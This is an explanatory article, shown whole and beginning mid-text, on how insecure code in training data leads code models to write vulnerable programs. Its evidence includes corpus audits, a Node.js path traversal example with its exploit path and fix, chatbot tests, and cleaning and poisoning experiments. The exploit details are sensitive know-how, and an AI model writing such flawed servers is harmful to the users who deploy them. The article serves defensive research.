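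Siddiq and colleagues ran Bandit on the same datasets, and the results were much closer to those of the other studies. Bandit flagged about 5% of the samples from CodeXGLUE, close to the 6% that Xia and Alalfi found in related data. It flagged 1.6% of the samples from APPS and 10.3% of those from Code Clippy. But it could not read 53% of the Code Clippy samples, many of which were documents or notebooks with a Python file extension. It flagged about 22% of the Code Clippy samples it could read.

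Assertions, which stop a program if a condition is false, made up 75% of the alerts in Code Clippy and 56% in CodeXGLUE. Bandit flags this minor habit because Python can skip assertions when it runs a program, so they are unreliable for security checks. Assertions are normal in tests, but Improta and colleagues excluded tests.

| Study | Code examined | What counted as a flaw | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
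| Jahanshahi and Mockus | The Stack v2, small set | File replaced in a commit naming a CVE | 0.02% |
| Jahanshahi and Mockus | The Stack v2, small set | File replaced in any apparent bug fix | About 1.5% |
| Improta and colleagues | Python functions from The Stack | Semgrep security alert | About 1% |
| Improta and colleagues | Python functions from The Stack | Any Semgrep alert | 4.98% |
| Xia and Alalfi | Part of CodeSearchNet | Bandit alert | 6% |
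| Siddiq and colleagues | APPS, CodeXGLUE, Code Clippy | Bandit alert | 1.6%, 5%, 10.3% |
| Siddiq and colleagues | APPS, CodeXGLUE, Code Clippy | Pylint alert | 69%, 97%, 39% |

### Code that an attacker could exploit

None of these studies attacked the code to see whether the flaws were exploitable. Siddiq and colleagues came closest by reviewing 380 Bandit alerts, including a few from AI-written code, and accepting 345 (91%) as possibly exploitable. Since so many of the alerts concerned assertions, the reviewers must have applied a generous standard. Nearly half of the alerts in APPS were for `eval`, a Python function that executes text as code. That is dangerous on a public website, but nobody normally attacks a solution to a programming exercise.

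For training, exploitability matters less than the ratio of insecure to safe versions of the same code. The published percentages do not measure this ratio because they are shares of all files or functions, most of which never query a database or handle a password. If two of every hundred functions query a database, and one of those two joins user input into the command, then 1% of the functions are vulnerable but half of the database examples in the training data are insecure.

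## How a copied insecure pattern becomes a model's default

One insecure pattern with an unusually well-documented history is a short file server for Node.js, which runs JavaScript programs outside a web browser. In *Eradicating the Unseen*, Akhoundali, Hamidi and colleagues (2025) traced it from a snippet posted in 2010 to 1,756 exploitable projects on GitHub, then asked chatbots to write the same kind of server.

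### A file server that sends out too much

A file server answers web requests with files from one public folder. This is a shortened version of the researchers' example:

```js
http.createServer(function (request, response) {
  const uri = url.parse(request.url).pathname;
  const filename = path.join(process.cwd(), uri);
  response.end(fs.readFileSync(filename));
}).listen(8080);
```

The third line joins the server's folder to the path the visitor requested. In a file path, two dots mean "go up one folder", and `path.join` applies them after joining the two parts. Suppose the server runs in `/home/myapp` and a visitor requests `/../../etc/passwd`. The result is `/etc/passwd`, a list of the machine's user accounts that is outside the public folder.

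This weakness is called path traversal (CWE-22). An attacker can read any file the server program has permission to read, including one that lists the server's environment variables, where programmers often keep passwords and access keys. The fourth line also loads the whole file into memory before sending it, so a request for an endless file such as `/dev/urandom` can crash the server.

One extra line before the join is enough to stop the attack:

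```js
if (uri.includes("..")) return response.end();
```

The check also rejects the occasional harmless file name with two dots in it. If the program decodes the address (turning `%2e` back into a dot), the check has to come after the decoding.

A developer who suspects the flaw will probably type the attack into a browser, where it will fail because browsers resolve the dots before sending the request. The server receives `/etc/passwd`, looks for `/home/myapp/etc/passwd` and finds nothing. The command-line tool curl also resolves the dots unless the user adds `--path-as-is`. Attackers can use any program that sends the address unchanged. Ordinary use hides the flaw in the SQL query shown earlier, but this flaw can go unnoticed even in a deliberate test. Akhoundali and colleagues think this is the main reason developers went on believing that the code was safe.

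### From one snippet to 1,756 projects

The oldest copy the researchers found was posted in 2010 on Gist, GitHub's snippet-sharing service. It has 543 stars and 204 forks, which is a lot for a snippet. A commenter warned in 2012 that the code was vulnerable. Another developer raised the same concern in 2014, and someone tested the code and replied that it was safe. The argument started again in 2018, when a developer insisted that the latest person to complain had not understood the issue.

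By 2015 a version had reached Mozilla's developer documentation, where it stayed until a fix in 2022. Another version appeared in a Stack Overflow answer in late 2015. People edited that answer several times, but it was still vulnerable when the researchers wrote their paper. On a second Stack Overflow page, a developer suspected the flaw in 2016 but could not confirm it and did not pursue it. One of the two pages has had more than 758,000 views. Several Node.js courses also taught the pattern. Nobody seems to have confirmed the flaw in those years by posting a working attack.

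To measure the spread, Akhoundali and colleagues searched GitHub for files that contained the relevant function names and found 41,870 files from 40,546 projects. Semgrep flagged 8,397 of them. They then tried to run each flagged program in an isolated container with a marker file outside the public folder, and requested that file. Just over half of the programs (4,489) ran, and 1,756 of those returned the marker file. These tests demonstrated the flaws, whereas the corpus audits did not. The median severity score was 9.1 out of 10.

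The true number is certainly higher. GitHub's search returns at most 1,000 results per query, and the researchers could only partly work around the limit. They also manually started the 30 most popular projects that had failed to run automatically, and found that nine were vulnerable.

Of 464 projects that received full details and a patch, only 63 (14%) fixed the flaw. The figure of about 1,600 patched projects in Universiteit Leiden's *Vulnerability in open-source code has been floating around for 15 years* (2025) counts patches that the researchers' software generated and tested on its own copies, not repairs by project owners. Most of the vulnerable files presumably remain on GitHub, where the next crawl can collect them. Akhoundali and colleagues mention CVEs for only two projects, so an audit that searches for CVE identifiers would miss nearly all of these files.

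### What chatbots wrote when asked for a file server

The researchers then asked chatbots for a static file server that used no third-party libraries. In one series of conversations, they first asked without mentioning security, then asked the chatbot to make its code secure. In another, they asked for a secure server from the start. They repeated each series ten times per chatbot, which gave 80 programs for each condition. They then attacked every program.

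| Request | Vulnerable programs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| File server, no mention of security | 76 of 80 | 95% |
| Follow-up request to make that code secure | 42 of 80 | 52.5% |
| Secure file server, requested from the start | 56 of 80 | 70% |

At ten programs per chatbot, the eighty programs came from eight chatbots or chatbot settings. They included GPT-3.5 and three modes of Microsoft's Copilot chatbot (creative, balanced and precise), which is a different product from GitHub Copilot. The trade outlet Cyber Security News also lists GPT-4, Claude and Gemini. GPT-3.5 and Copilot's balanced mode produced no secure servers under any of the three conditions. Copilot's precise mode did best after the follow-up request.

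The follow-up request worked better than asking for security at the start, which is a little surprising. Perhaps finding a hole in a finished program is easier than avoiding one while writing it. But the gap is 14 programs out of 80, and ten answers from the same chatbot are not ten independent tests, so the gap could easily be smaller or larger with other chatbots. The fall from 95% is harder to attribute to chance.

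These models are old (GPT-3.5 came out in 2022), and no one appears to have published a repeat of the test on models from 2025 or 2026. Current models might well do better on this server, partly because the flaw has had some publicity. But they still write plenty of other insecure code. CyberScoop reports that in 2026 tests by the security company Veracode, the average pass rate was about 56%, and newer models such as GPT-5.5 came closer to 70%.

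Akhoundali and colleagues tested only what the chatbots wrote and could not see what any of them had trained on. Their conclusion that the models learned the pattern from its many public copies is therefore a reasonable guess that the test does not confirm. They leave open whether GitHub projects or tutorials contributed more.

An alternative explanation is that the mistake is easy to make. `path.join` is the obvious function for the job, and a model that knew Node.js well might misuse it this way without having seen a copy of the 2010 snippet. People still make similar mistakes. A vulnerability record published in August 2026 by CIRCL, Luxembourg's computer incident response centre, describes code in Node-RED, a tool for connecting devices and online services, that joins a library folder to a user's path without any check.

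An open model such as StarCoder2 would make a better test because anyone can search its training files. A researcher could count the safe and unsafe file servers in those files and compare the ratio with the ratio in the model's output. A match would still be only a correlation, but it would connect the output to known training files.

### The share that matters is the share of the task

GitHub had over 254 million public repositories in April 2025, so the 1,756 exploitable projects are about one in 145,000. Even if the true number were ten times higher, this pattern would be a tiny part of any large corpus, yet the chatbots wrote it 95% of the time.

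The two figures are compatible because they have different denominators, as in the earlier database query example. When the preceding tokens are a request for a Node.js file server and the first few lines of one, the relevant training examples are other file servers. Millions of sorting functions and web page layouts have almost no effect on what the model writes next.

In symbols, P(insecure | task) is the share of insecure versions among all the solutions to one task. The share for the whole corpus is an average of these, weighted by how common each task is:

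P(insecure) = Σ P(task) × P(insecure | task)

Suppose file servers make up 0.01% of the functions in a corpus, and 90% of them have the flaw. They then add 0.009 percentage points to the corpus-wide rate of insecure functions. Improta and colleagues found security issues in about 1% of the Python functions they scanned, which could include a great many small tasks that are usually coded insecurely. A model trained on such a corpus can have a very high failure rate on a benchmark made up of these tasks, even though 99% of the functions in the corpus raise no security alert.

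The training penalty pushes the probability a model gives a pattern towards that pattern's share of the code for the task. Say that eight of every ten file servers in the corpus read the file straight after the join, and the other two check the path first. A model that gives the unsafe continuation a probability of 0.8 has an average penalty of 0.50 at that point. If it gives both continuations 0.5, the penalty is 0.69. If it gives the unsafe one 0.99, the penalty is 0.93, because the two safe files in every ten now incur a very large penalty. The penalty is lowest at exactly 0.8. A real model only approximates this, and it also generalises from related code, such as file servers in other languages.

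Nobody has measured the actual share for Node.js file servers. Semgrep flagged 20% of the files that the researchers managed to download, far below the output rate of 95%. The 20% may understate the share among file servers, because the search matched function names and many of the unflagged files may not have been file servers. The count also leaves out Stack Overflow, Mozilla's documentation and the courses, and a model may learn more about how to answer a request from a question followed by an answer than from a file in a project.

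The wording of the request matters for the same reason. The researchers ruled out third-party libraries, so the 95% figure applies only to a narrow request for which hand-written servers are the only relevant examples. Many Node.js developers serve files with a library such as Express, whose file-serving function checks paths itself. A chatbot that was free to use Express would probably have written far fewer vulnerable servers.

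Adding the word "secure" to the request should also favour code that its authors described as secure, which helps only if those descriptions are right. Two developers who discussed the original snippet insisted that it was safe, one of them after testing it, so the public record contains confident statements that vulnerable code is safe.

### Sampling can make a common version nearly universal

A trained model produces probabilities, and the program running it then has to pick a token. How it picks depends on a setting called temperature, written T. The program raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results so that they add up to 1:

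new p = p^(1/T) / (sum of p^(1/T) over all options)

A sampling temperature of 1 leaves the model's token probabilities unchanged. Lower temperatures favour the tokens that were already most likely, and developers often use them for code because they want the most reliable answer rather than a varied one.

If an insecure pattern appears in four-fifths of the training examples and the model learns that proportion, it gives the insecure continuation a probability of 0.8 and the safe one 0.2, or odds of 4 to 1. Sampling at temperature T raises those odds to the power 1/T. At a temperature of 0.5, the odds become 16 to 1, and the model writes the insecure version about 94% of the time. At 0.2, the odds become 1,024 to 1, and the model writes the insecure version 99.9% of the time, so a user would almost never see the safe one.

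| Learned probability of the insecure version | T = 1 | T = 0.5 | T = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 80% | 94% | 99.9% |
| 0.6 | 60% | 69% | 88% |
| 0.4 | 40% | 31% | 12% |

In the bottom row, the safe version is in the majority, so a low temperature instead makes the flaw rarer in the output than in the training data. A low temperature amplifies the more common version, whether or not it is secure, so a modest change in the training mix could change the output a lot if it moved the insecure share from just above half to just below.

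This also makes it hard to infer the learned probability from a model's output. A failure rate of 95% would fit a learned probability of about 0.81 at a temperature of 0.5, but only 0.64 at 0.2. Ordinary chatbot users usually cannot see the temperature. Instruction tuning and reinforcement learning also shift the probabilities, so the output rate does not directly reflect how common the pattern is in the pretraining corpus.

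The example simplifies the choice to a single token. In the file server, the model makes that choice roughly at the start of the line after `uri` gets its value, where the program either begins a check or goes on to build the file name. But a model can also add a check later or choose a different function, and temperature acts separately on every token.

Akhoundali and colleagues raised the temperature to 1.2 when they had GPT-4 write patches for the vulnerable projects, because a model that always gave the same answer would repeat a faulty patch on every retry. At that setting, the 80% in the example falls to about 76%.

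### Memorised copies and learned patterns

A model can reproduce insecure code in two ways. In verbatim memorisation, it repeats a training passage nearly word for word, including details such as variable names and comments. This is more likely if the passage appeared many times in the corpus. With a learned pattern, the model writes new code, with names that suit the request, but uses the same insecure approach as most of the relevant examples in its training data.

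The file-server test does not separate the two, because the researchers attacked the generated programs without comparing their text with the 2010 snippet or its descendants. Still, the vulnerable projects differed so much in variable names and coding style that the researchers needed a language model to write a separate patch for each. A model trained on many such variants would probably have learned what they had in common.

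Memorised flaws and learned ones need different fixes. Deduplication works against memorisation but, as noted earlier, not against flaws that recur in otherwise different files. Removing one offending file, or blocking output that matches known public code, would also deal with a memorised passage but not a learned pattern. To change a learned pattern, a developer has to change the balance of examples for the task or train the model against the pattern later.

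### Choices that users leave to the model

Most people who ask for a file server say what it should serve but don't mention dots in file paths. In *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Monoculture*, Burtch (2026) studied what happens to details like this when people write code with AI, using 61,565 Python programs published between 2019 and mid-2026 for 285 Kaggle competitions. In these competitions, contestants build machine-learning models for a set problem.

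The clearest result concerns the random seed, a starting number that makes a program's random choices repeatable. Almost any number will do, but programmers have long liked 42, after the joke in Douglas Adams's novel *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy*. When ChatGPT came out in November 2022, about 42% of the submissions that set a seed used this value (a coincidence), and the share had been growing by about 0.3 percentage points a month. Afterwards it grew by about 1.2 points a month, and in May 2026 it reached 91.9%. (Burtch's text gives 0.92 points for the later period, but in the regression table that figure is the increase over the earlier rate.)

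This is consistent with amplification, since a value that was already the most popular choice, though not a majority, became nearly universal once people began to get their code from models. Other things also changed in those years, but Burtch has some more direct evidence. A classifier scored each program's comments for signs of AI writing. For the same contestant and competition, moving from the bottom of that scale to the top was associated with a 12.5-point higher probability of using 42.

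Burtch then asked whether whole programs had become more alike, and measured this in two ways. One compares the words and symbols in the code, giving more weight to rarer ones. The other uses an embedding model, which turns each program into a list of numbers so that programs with a similar purpose and method are close together. To check that the measures capture different things, Burtch wrote five kinds of machine-learning program in five naming styles. The first measure grouped them mostly by style and the second mostly by method. Burtch masked seeds in both measures, so the spread of 42 as a seed could not produce the result by itself.

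On the first measure, submissions to the same competition became more alike after ChatGPT's release. The average distance between them fell by 0.0017 a month relative to the earlier trend, or about 0.07 over three and a half years, from a starting level of about 0.78. The convergence was strongest in variable names, argument names and the functions for loading, handling and plotting data, but calls to machine-learning algorithms showed no such effect. On the second measure, Burtch found no significant change in how far apart the approaches were.

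Approaches may have converged slightly, even though the measured change was not significant. The estimate is a fall of 0.0007 a month, and its margin of error includes a fall as large as the one for wording. Competitions with more AI-written comments also had somewhat more similar approaches, although the association was only about half as strong as for wording. Firmer evidence comes from a separate measure, the number of independent directions in which submissions vary, which fell clearly for wording but not for approaches. So wording has converged more than approaches have.

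Burtch suggests that people specify some choices and delegate others. A contestant who cares about winning will name the algorithm but leave the seed, variable names and data loading to the assistant. The delegated choices then converge on the model's defaults. This fits the results well, though Burtch offers it as an interpretation and did not observe what contestants typed.

The same explanation seems to extend to security, which users often leave unstated, but Burtch did not test this. The file-server experiment offers a rough check. If delegation explains the flaw, asking for security should help, and the failure rate did fall, from 95% to 70%. It probably stayed that high because "secure" is not a specific instruction. Unlike a Kaggle contestant who names an algorithm, a user who asks for a secure server still leaves the model to work out which checks it requires.

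More exact instructions seem to produce better fixes. When Akhoundali and colleagues asked chatbots to repair the path traversal flaw without further guidance, the results were erratic, and some patches created a new vulnerability by displaying the requested path on the web page. They then told GPT-4 to block the request early and leave the existing variables alone, and it produced 1,600 patches that passed the automatic checks, usually by the second attempt. The comparison is not fair, because the software allowed up to 20 retries and the model was editing existing code. But it does suggest that a model can leave out the check by default even when it is able to write it.

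The extension is also limited because a shared default need not be bad; seed 42, for example, is harmless. If most public examples of a database query used placeholders, the same process would spread safe queries to people who had never heard of SQL injection. Delegation explains why people's code becomes uniform, but whether that code is insecure depends on which version the model tends to write for the task.

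Kaggle is also unusual because contestants have a strong reason to differ from each other. Burtch expects more convergence in routine production work, such as building a login page, where originality isn't rewarded. Kaggle competitions with more similar submissions saw larger drops between the public scores and the final ones, which are calculated on hidden data. This is only an association, but it is what one would expect if many contestants had the same blind spot.

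### One insecure example in the prompt

A code assistant draws on the user's existing files as well as its training, so some insecure output might come from insecure code already in the project. *SoK* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2025), a review of security in AI coding tools with some new experiments, tested this with six models: GPT-4o, o3, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Qwen3 and Llama 4.

Researchers took 200 real C and C++ functions with both a vulnerable and a repaired version available. They gave each model one version and had it write a new function in the same programming style for a different problem. The two groups differed only in whether the example contained the flaw. They then used a language model to check whether the new function had the same type of weakness.

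| Model | After the repaired example | After the vulnerable example | Difference, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 45.5% | 46.5% | +1.0 |
| Qwen3 | 45.5% | 48.0% | +2.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 50.0% | 53.0% | +3.0 |
| Llama 4 | 47.5% | 50.5% | +3.0 |
| o3 | 40.5% | 45.0% | +4.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 43.5% | 49.0% | +5.5 |

None of the differences was statistically significant. Wu and colleagues conclude that the weaknesses reflect patterns learned in training, and that the models do not pick up vulnerabilities from a single example. They got similar results with other prompts, including one that told the model to copy the example's approach to error handling, "or lack thereof".

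The first conclusion may be slightly too strong, because a real effect of a few points would be easy to miss. All six differences are in the same direction, and with 200 functions in each group, each has a margin of error of about ten points. But the contrast with the rate after a repaired example is large. If about 45% of the new functions have the weakness when the example does not, the example cannot be its main source.

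That 45% also needs care, because the models never worked without an example. A repaired function usually differs from the vulnerable one by only a few lines, so both groups saw similarly risky C code. The judging is also a problem, because in a separate experiment in the same review, these six models scored between 0.61 and 0.66 at recognising vulnerable functions, on a scale where 1 is perfect. Errors of that size could inflate the rate in both groups and blur a difference between them. A single function is also a weak stand-in for a project in which every file builds its queries by joining strings.

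The experiment therefore makes training the more likely source but doesn't show what in the training is responsible. The cause isn't necessarily insecure code. Wu and colleagues also trained two smaller models further on online comments that contained no code, then had them solve HumanEval problems. The combined rate of Bandit and Pylint warnings for a Llama model rose from 14.4% to 15.5% after eight passes through ordinary comments, and to 20.3% after eight passes through toxic ones. Wu and colleagues describe these as vulnerability rates, but most of the warnings came from Pylint, which mainly checks code quality. The rate of Bandit warnings alone rose from 1.2% to 2.7% with both kinds of comments.

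## What happens when insecure code is removed from the training data

The file-server tests showed what chatbots write, but nobody outside the companies could check what they had been trained on. A more direct test is to delete the insecure examples, retrain the model and see whether its output changes.

### One model, with and without the flagged functions

Improta and colleagues tested the effect of removing insecure code by fine-tuning two copies of DeepSeek-Coder, an open code model. Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on a smaller dataset. They used the version with 1.3 billion parameters, which its developer had pretrained on 2 trillion tokens. They trained one copy on all 4.4 million Python functions from their Semgrep scan of The Stack, each paired with its English description. For the other copy, they first deleted the functions Semgrep had flagged and another 37,253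 with syntax errors, together about 6% of the set. Each run took about 48 hours on three graphics cards.

The original model and the two fine-tuned copies then each wrote 551,641 functions from descriptions the researchers had held back, and Semgrep scanned the results.

| | Original model | Fine-tuned on all functions | Fine-tuned on cleaned functions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Functions with a flagged issue | 7.09% | 5.85% | 2.16% |
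| Functions with syntax errors | 15.45% | 7.13% | 6.68% |
| All issues | 62,715 | 73,251 | 22,466 |
| Security issues | about 5,150 | about 5,030 | about 2,760 |
| HumanEval problems solved at the first attempt | 39% | 51% | 50% |

Cleaning the data cut the share of flagged functions by nearly two-thirds without obviously reducing correctness. A difference of one percentage point on HumanEval is only one or two problems, and both fine-tuned models reproduced the original programmer's function exactly about 11% of the time.

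Both models worked from the same descriptions, so their answers can be paired. Improta and colleagues report an odds ratio of 6.37. If this is the usual odds ratio for paired data, only the model trained on all functions wrote flagged code for about 24,100 descriptions, only the model trained on the cleaned data did for about 3,800, and both did for about 8,100. Cleaning the data therefore made some answers worse, but it improved many more.

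One description asked for a hash (a short fingerprint) of a vehicle's listing number. The two models gave almost the same answer:

```python
hashlib.md5(str(listing_id).encode("utf-8")).hexdigest()     # all functions
hashlib.sha256(str(listing_id).encode("utf-8")).hexdigest()  # cleaned functions
```

Semgrep flags MD5 because attackers can construct two inputs with the same hash. That is a serious problem for a digital signature but probably not for a column of listing numbers. The model had clearly learned a different coding pattern, but the change made this program hardly any safer.

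Removing insecure examples reduced insecure output, but by much less than the headline figures suggest, because those figures cover every kind of issue and most of the issues have nothing to do with security. The paper reports that security issues made up 6.87% of the 73,251 issues for the model trained on all functions and 12.29% of the 22,466 for the other model. The number of security issues therefore fell by 45%, compared with 69% for all issues. Breaches of good practice fell by about 75%.

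The model's code still contained about 2,760 security issues, even though Semgrep could detect no security flaws in the cleaned training functions. The model must have learned these patterns elsewhere, most likely in pretraining, or produced the flaws without copying them from existing code.

Fine-tuning on the uncleaned functions barely changed the number of security issues. The fine-tuned model's output still had 5,030, affecting at most 0.9% of the functions it wrote. The original model had about the same rate before fine-tuning, so the closeness to the 1% of training functions with a security issue doesn't show that the model learned this frequency from its data. The original model's true rate may also have been higher, since Semgrep can easily miss flaws in code with syntax errors.

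### How much the result can bear

Semgrep both selected the functions to delete and checked the output, so any insecure code that its rules miss stayed in the cleaned dataset, and the same rules would miss similar code in the output. In the study of AI-written code described earlier, Semgrep found only 54% of the flaws. If that figure held here, and cleaning had no effect on the flaws Semgrep misses, the real fall in security flaws would be about 24% instead of 45%. The fall could also be larger, if training on fewer obvious flaws leads a model to write more secure code in general. A second analyser, or a manual review of a few hundred unflagged functions from each model, would help settle this.

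The experiment also changed only the fine-tuning data. Each example had at most 1,024 tokens, so the whole set came to no more than 4.5 billion tokens, less than 0.25% of what DeepSeek-Coder had seen in pretraining. Such a small amount of late training made a difference, which is encouraging, but the experiment cannot show what would happen if a developer removed insecure code from the pretraining data.

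Some of the most common flaws in the model's output were rare in its training data. The model often left out the parentheses needed to call a function, or wrote an `if` statement whose two branches did the same thing. Improta and colleagues say that people seldom write such code. Maintainability problems, the category that includes both mistakes, made up 65% of the issues in the output of the model trained on all functions, but only about 20% of the flagged training functions had one. Even so, maintainability problems fell by about 71% after cleaning, and the researchers don't explain why.

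The experiment also has smaller limitations. The researchers trained each version only once, so we don't know how much results would vary between runs on identical data. They removed syntax errors along with flagged code. They also kept the saved copy of each model that best predicted the validation data, which came about 80% of the way through the full dataset but at the end of the cleaned one. These limitations seem unlikely to explain the gap between 5.85% and 2.16%, though they could shift the security figure somewhat.

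### Two smaller experiments

Xia and Alalfi ran a similar comparison with CodeT5, an older code model. They trained one version on all the functions from their Bandit scan and another on the 94% that Bandit had not flagged. They then gave both models five requests: encrypt a string, look up a user in an SQL database, run a shell command, evaluate an expression and load data from a file.

Most of the output was too broken to judge. For the encryption request, both models repeated the same input checks more than 40 times and never encrypted anything. The programs for the shell command and the expression did not work either. Both models loaded the file safely. Only the database request showed a difference in security. The model trained on all functions inserted the user name directly into the query, while the model trained on unflagged functions used a placeholder.

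This is the same SQL flaw as in the earlier example, and the difference is in the expected direction, but it is only one difference, on one request. The researchers submitted each request three times and got the same answer every time, so the repeats added no information. The safer program's query was also badly garbled, and even with the query repaired, the program would report that every user exists, because it never checks the result. Xia and Alalfi fairly describe their evidence as weak, but in their abstract they state without qualification that the curated dataset led to fewer security issues.

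Cotroneo, Improta and colleagues (2023), in *Vulnerabilities in AI Code Generators*, added insecure code rather than removing it. They were studying deliberate attacks on training data, but the results also bear on ordinary flaws. They took a clean dataset and replaced some of the safe answers with insecure ones that did the same job, leaving the requests unchanged. The number of examples and the mix of tasks therefore stayed the same, which is not true when researchers delete functions.

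With only safe answers in the training data, none of the three models wrote vulnerable code for any of the 100 test requests. As the share of insecure answers rose, the models generally wrote vulnerable code more often, and for the two pretrained models, vulnerable output rose faster than that share. A likely reason is that each experiment added insecure answers for one group of weaknesses and then tested requests from the same group, so insecure answers made up a larger share of the relevant examples than of the whole dataset.

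This is good evidence that the share of insecure code in the training data affects the output. But the dataset had only 823 pairs of requests and answers, and the models were small and are now old. The researchers also chose test requests because they could lead to insecure code, so the rates are weak evidence about everyday programming.

### No comparison yet at the scale of pretraining

The survey *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* identifies pretraining data as the root cause of insecure output. None of these experiments changed that data, and no published study appears to have pretrained the same code model with and without insecure files and compared the security of its output. In their review, He and colleagues found that few studies isolate a single property of the training data while keeping the model and its settings the same.

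At least one developer has filtered a pretraining corpus for vulnerabilities. *aiXcoder-7B* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes a 7-billion-parameter model trained on 1.2 trillion tokens. Its code came from version 1.2 of The Stack and from popular GitHub repositories that the developer had collected. The developer deleted files it could not parse, then used SonarQube, a static analyser, to find and delete files with defects, vulnerabilities and other quality problems.

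The resulting model solved 54.9% of HumanEval problems on the first attempt, compared with 46.3% for the much larger StarCoder2-15B. A developer can therefore filter this heavily and still get a competitive model. But the team also used different training methods and removed the lowest-scoring 10% of repositories, so we can't tell from the score how much the SonarQube step contributed. The team's benchmarks measured how accurately the model completes code but didn't measure how secure that code is.

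Fujii, Tajima and colleagues show in *Rewriting Pre-Training Data Boosts LLM Performance in Math and Code* that improving a corpus doesn't require deleting so much of it. They rewrote Python code from The Stack v2 into a dataset of about 16.1 billion tokens to make models better at programming. A similar process could presumably rewrite insecure code.

One obvious reason the comparison is missing is that pretraining a large model twice is very expensive. A smaller test seems feasible, such as repeating Ben Allal and colleagues' experiment with a vulnerability filter in place of the one based on GitHub stars.

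### Deleting insecure files or repairing them

Repairing a vulnerable file helps a model more than deleting it because the repair leaves a safe example in its place. Suppose a corpus has ten file servers, eight of them vulnerable, and an analyser finds four of the vulnerable ones. Deleting those four leaves four vulnerable servers and two safe ones, so 67% of the remaining examples are vulnerable. Repairing them instead leaves four vulnerable servers and six safe ones, which lowers the vulnerable share to 40%.

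The gap can be much larger in the model's output than in the training data. If a model learned these proportions exactly and chose between the two versions in a single token at a temperature of 0.2, it would write the vulnerable version 97% of the time after the deletion and 12% of the time after the repair. Real models won't follow this calculation exactly, but an imperfect filter may achieve very little if the vulnerable version is still more common.

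Jahanshahi and Mockus propose repairing a corpus by replacing outdated files with newer versions. This would take fairly little work because their search through World of Code already links each blob to the version that replaced it. About 101 million blobs in the full dataset could be updated. They recommend taking all updates, not just those labelled as fixes, because programmers often fix code without saying so.

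They acknowledge that an update can introduce new bugs and that the next version of a file may not be the latest, so the search may need several rounds. Programmers will also keep finding flaws in the updated files, which means repeating the whole process for each new corpus. *TOSSS* (2026), which introduces a security test based on CVEs, similarly suggests training only on up-to-date versions of open-source software.

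This method corrects only flaws that somebody has already fixed, so it cannot improve the many files with a single recorded version. Many flaws with a CVE are also probably specific to one library, and a repaired image decoder is unlikely to teach a model much about database queries. Jahanshahi and Mockus did not test the effect on a model's output, and their estimate of the benefit depends on the assumption that models repeat their training data.

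A static analyser can find flaws in unmaintained files if its rules cover those flaws. Sonar, the company behind SonarQube, sells a service that automatically repairs more than 6,700 types of problem in training data and removes other low-quality code. Shaukat reports in *Announcing SonarSweep* that models fine-tuned on the processed data wrote code with up to 67% fewer vulnerabilities and 42% fewer bugs than models fine-tuned on the original data, with no loss of correctness. The tests used 4,442 Java tasks and models including Llama 3.1 70B and GPT-4o.

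Shaukat is Sonar's chief executive, and "up to" describes the best result, not a typical one. Sonar also evaluated the output using its own analysis, which raises the same problem as Semgrep's double role. The claim is still interesting because it concerns much larger models than those in the academic experiments. An independent test on the same models would be very useful.

### Fine-tuning on secure examples

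A developer can also leave the training data unchanged and teach the trained model to prefer secure code. Ordinary instruction tuning doesn't do this. *Instruction Tuning for Secure Code Generation*, which introduced a method called SafeCoder, found that four instruction-tuned models wrote secure code only about 60% of the time on its tests. Adding a request for security to the prompt did not help significantly.

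SafeCoder trains a model with three goals: to raise the probability of working code for general programming requests, to raise the probability of secure answers to security-related requests, and to lower the probability of vulnerable answers to those same requests. The vulnerable code stays in the training data as an example of what to avoid.

Security scores alone can make such methods look better than they are, because an empty program has no vulnerabilities. Wu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Secure Code Generation via Online Reinforcement Learning with Vulnerability Reward Model*, therefore use a combined score, the effective safety rate. For N programs it is

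effective safety rate = (1/N) × Σ (functionality × safety)

where functionality runs from 0 to 1 and safety is 1 if a program passes the security check and 0 if it fails. A secure program that does half of what the user asked for counts as half.

They compared SafeCoder with their own method, SecCoderX, on three models. These are averages over two benchmarks:

| Model | Training | Safe | Functionality | Effective safety rate |
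|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama-7B | None added | 44.0% | 39.4% | 20.0% |
| | SafeCoder | 50.0% | 30.9% | 17.2% |
| | SecCoderX | 49.0% | 41.8% | 21.9% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | None added | 47.6% | 52.4% | 28.4% |
| | SafeCoder | 44.4% | 37.7% | 19.5% |
| | SecCoderX | 55.4% | 51.0% | 31.9% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | None added | 47.6% | 57.3% | 32.5% |
| | SafeCoder | 43.7% | 40.4% | 20.2% |
| | SecCoderX | 54.0% | 56.3% | 35.8% |

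SafeCoder lowered the combined score of all three models and made both Qwen models less useful and, on average, less safe. But *Functional and Secure Code Generation with Task Vectors* (Wang, Das and colleagues, 2026) reported nearly the opposite result. With SafeCoder, the share of Qwen2.5-Coder-7B's programs that passed every functional test and raised no CodeQL alert increased from 60.0% to 75.3%.

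The two groups used different benchmarks, and Wu, Du and colleagues started from models that had already been instruction-tuned, so further tuning may have partly undone that earlier training. Either difference could explain the conflicting results. So far, whether SafeCoder helps seems to depend a lot on the model and the test.

### Adding and subtracting weights

The method of Wang and colleagues is unusual because it uses vulnerable examples to find out which changes to a model's weights to reverse. They fine-tuned one copy of a model to prefer secure code and another to prefer vulnerable code, using 803 pairs of programs that do the same job. Subtracting the original weights from each copy's weights gives a list of changes, called a task vector. They then combined the two:

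new weights = original weights + secure vector − 1.5 × vulnerable vector

This works only if the two vectors differ in the right way, and with ordinary fine-tuning they did not. Wang and colleagues measured their similarity at between 0.33 and 0.77, on a scale from −1 (opposite directions) to 1 (the same direction). Training on secure code and training on vulnerable code had therefore changed the models in similar ways. This makes sense because the two programs in each pair differ only in a few tokens, such as a placeholder instead of a joined string, so most of what a model learns from either program has nothing to do with security.

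Concentrating the training on the tokens where the two programs differ gave better results. The similarity fell to between −0.5 and −0.73 for the four Qwen and DeepSeek models, but stayed near zero for the two StarCoder2 models. The finding may also help explain why simply adding secure examples to a dataset can be inefficient.

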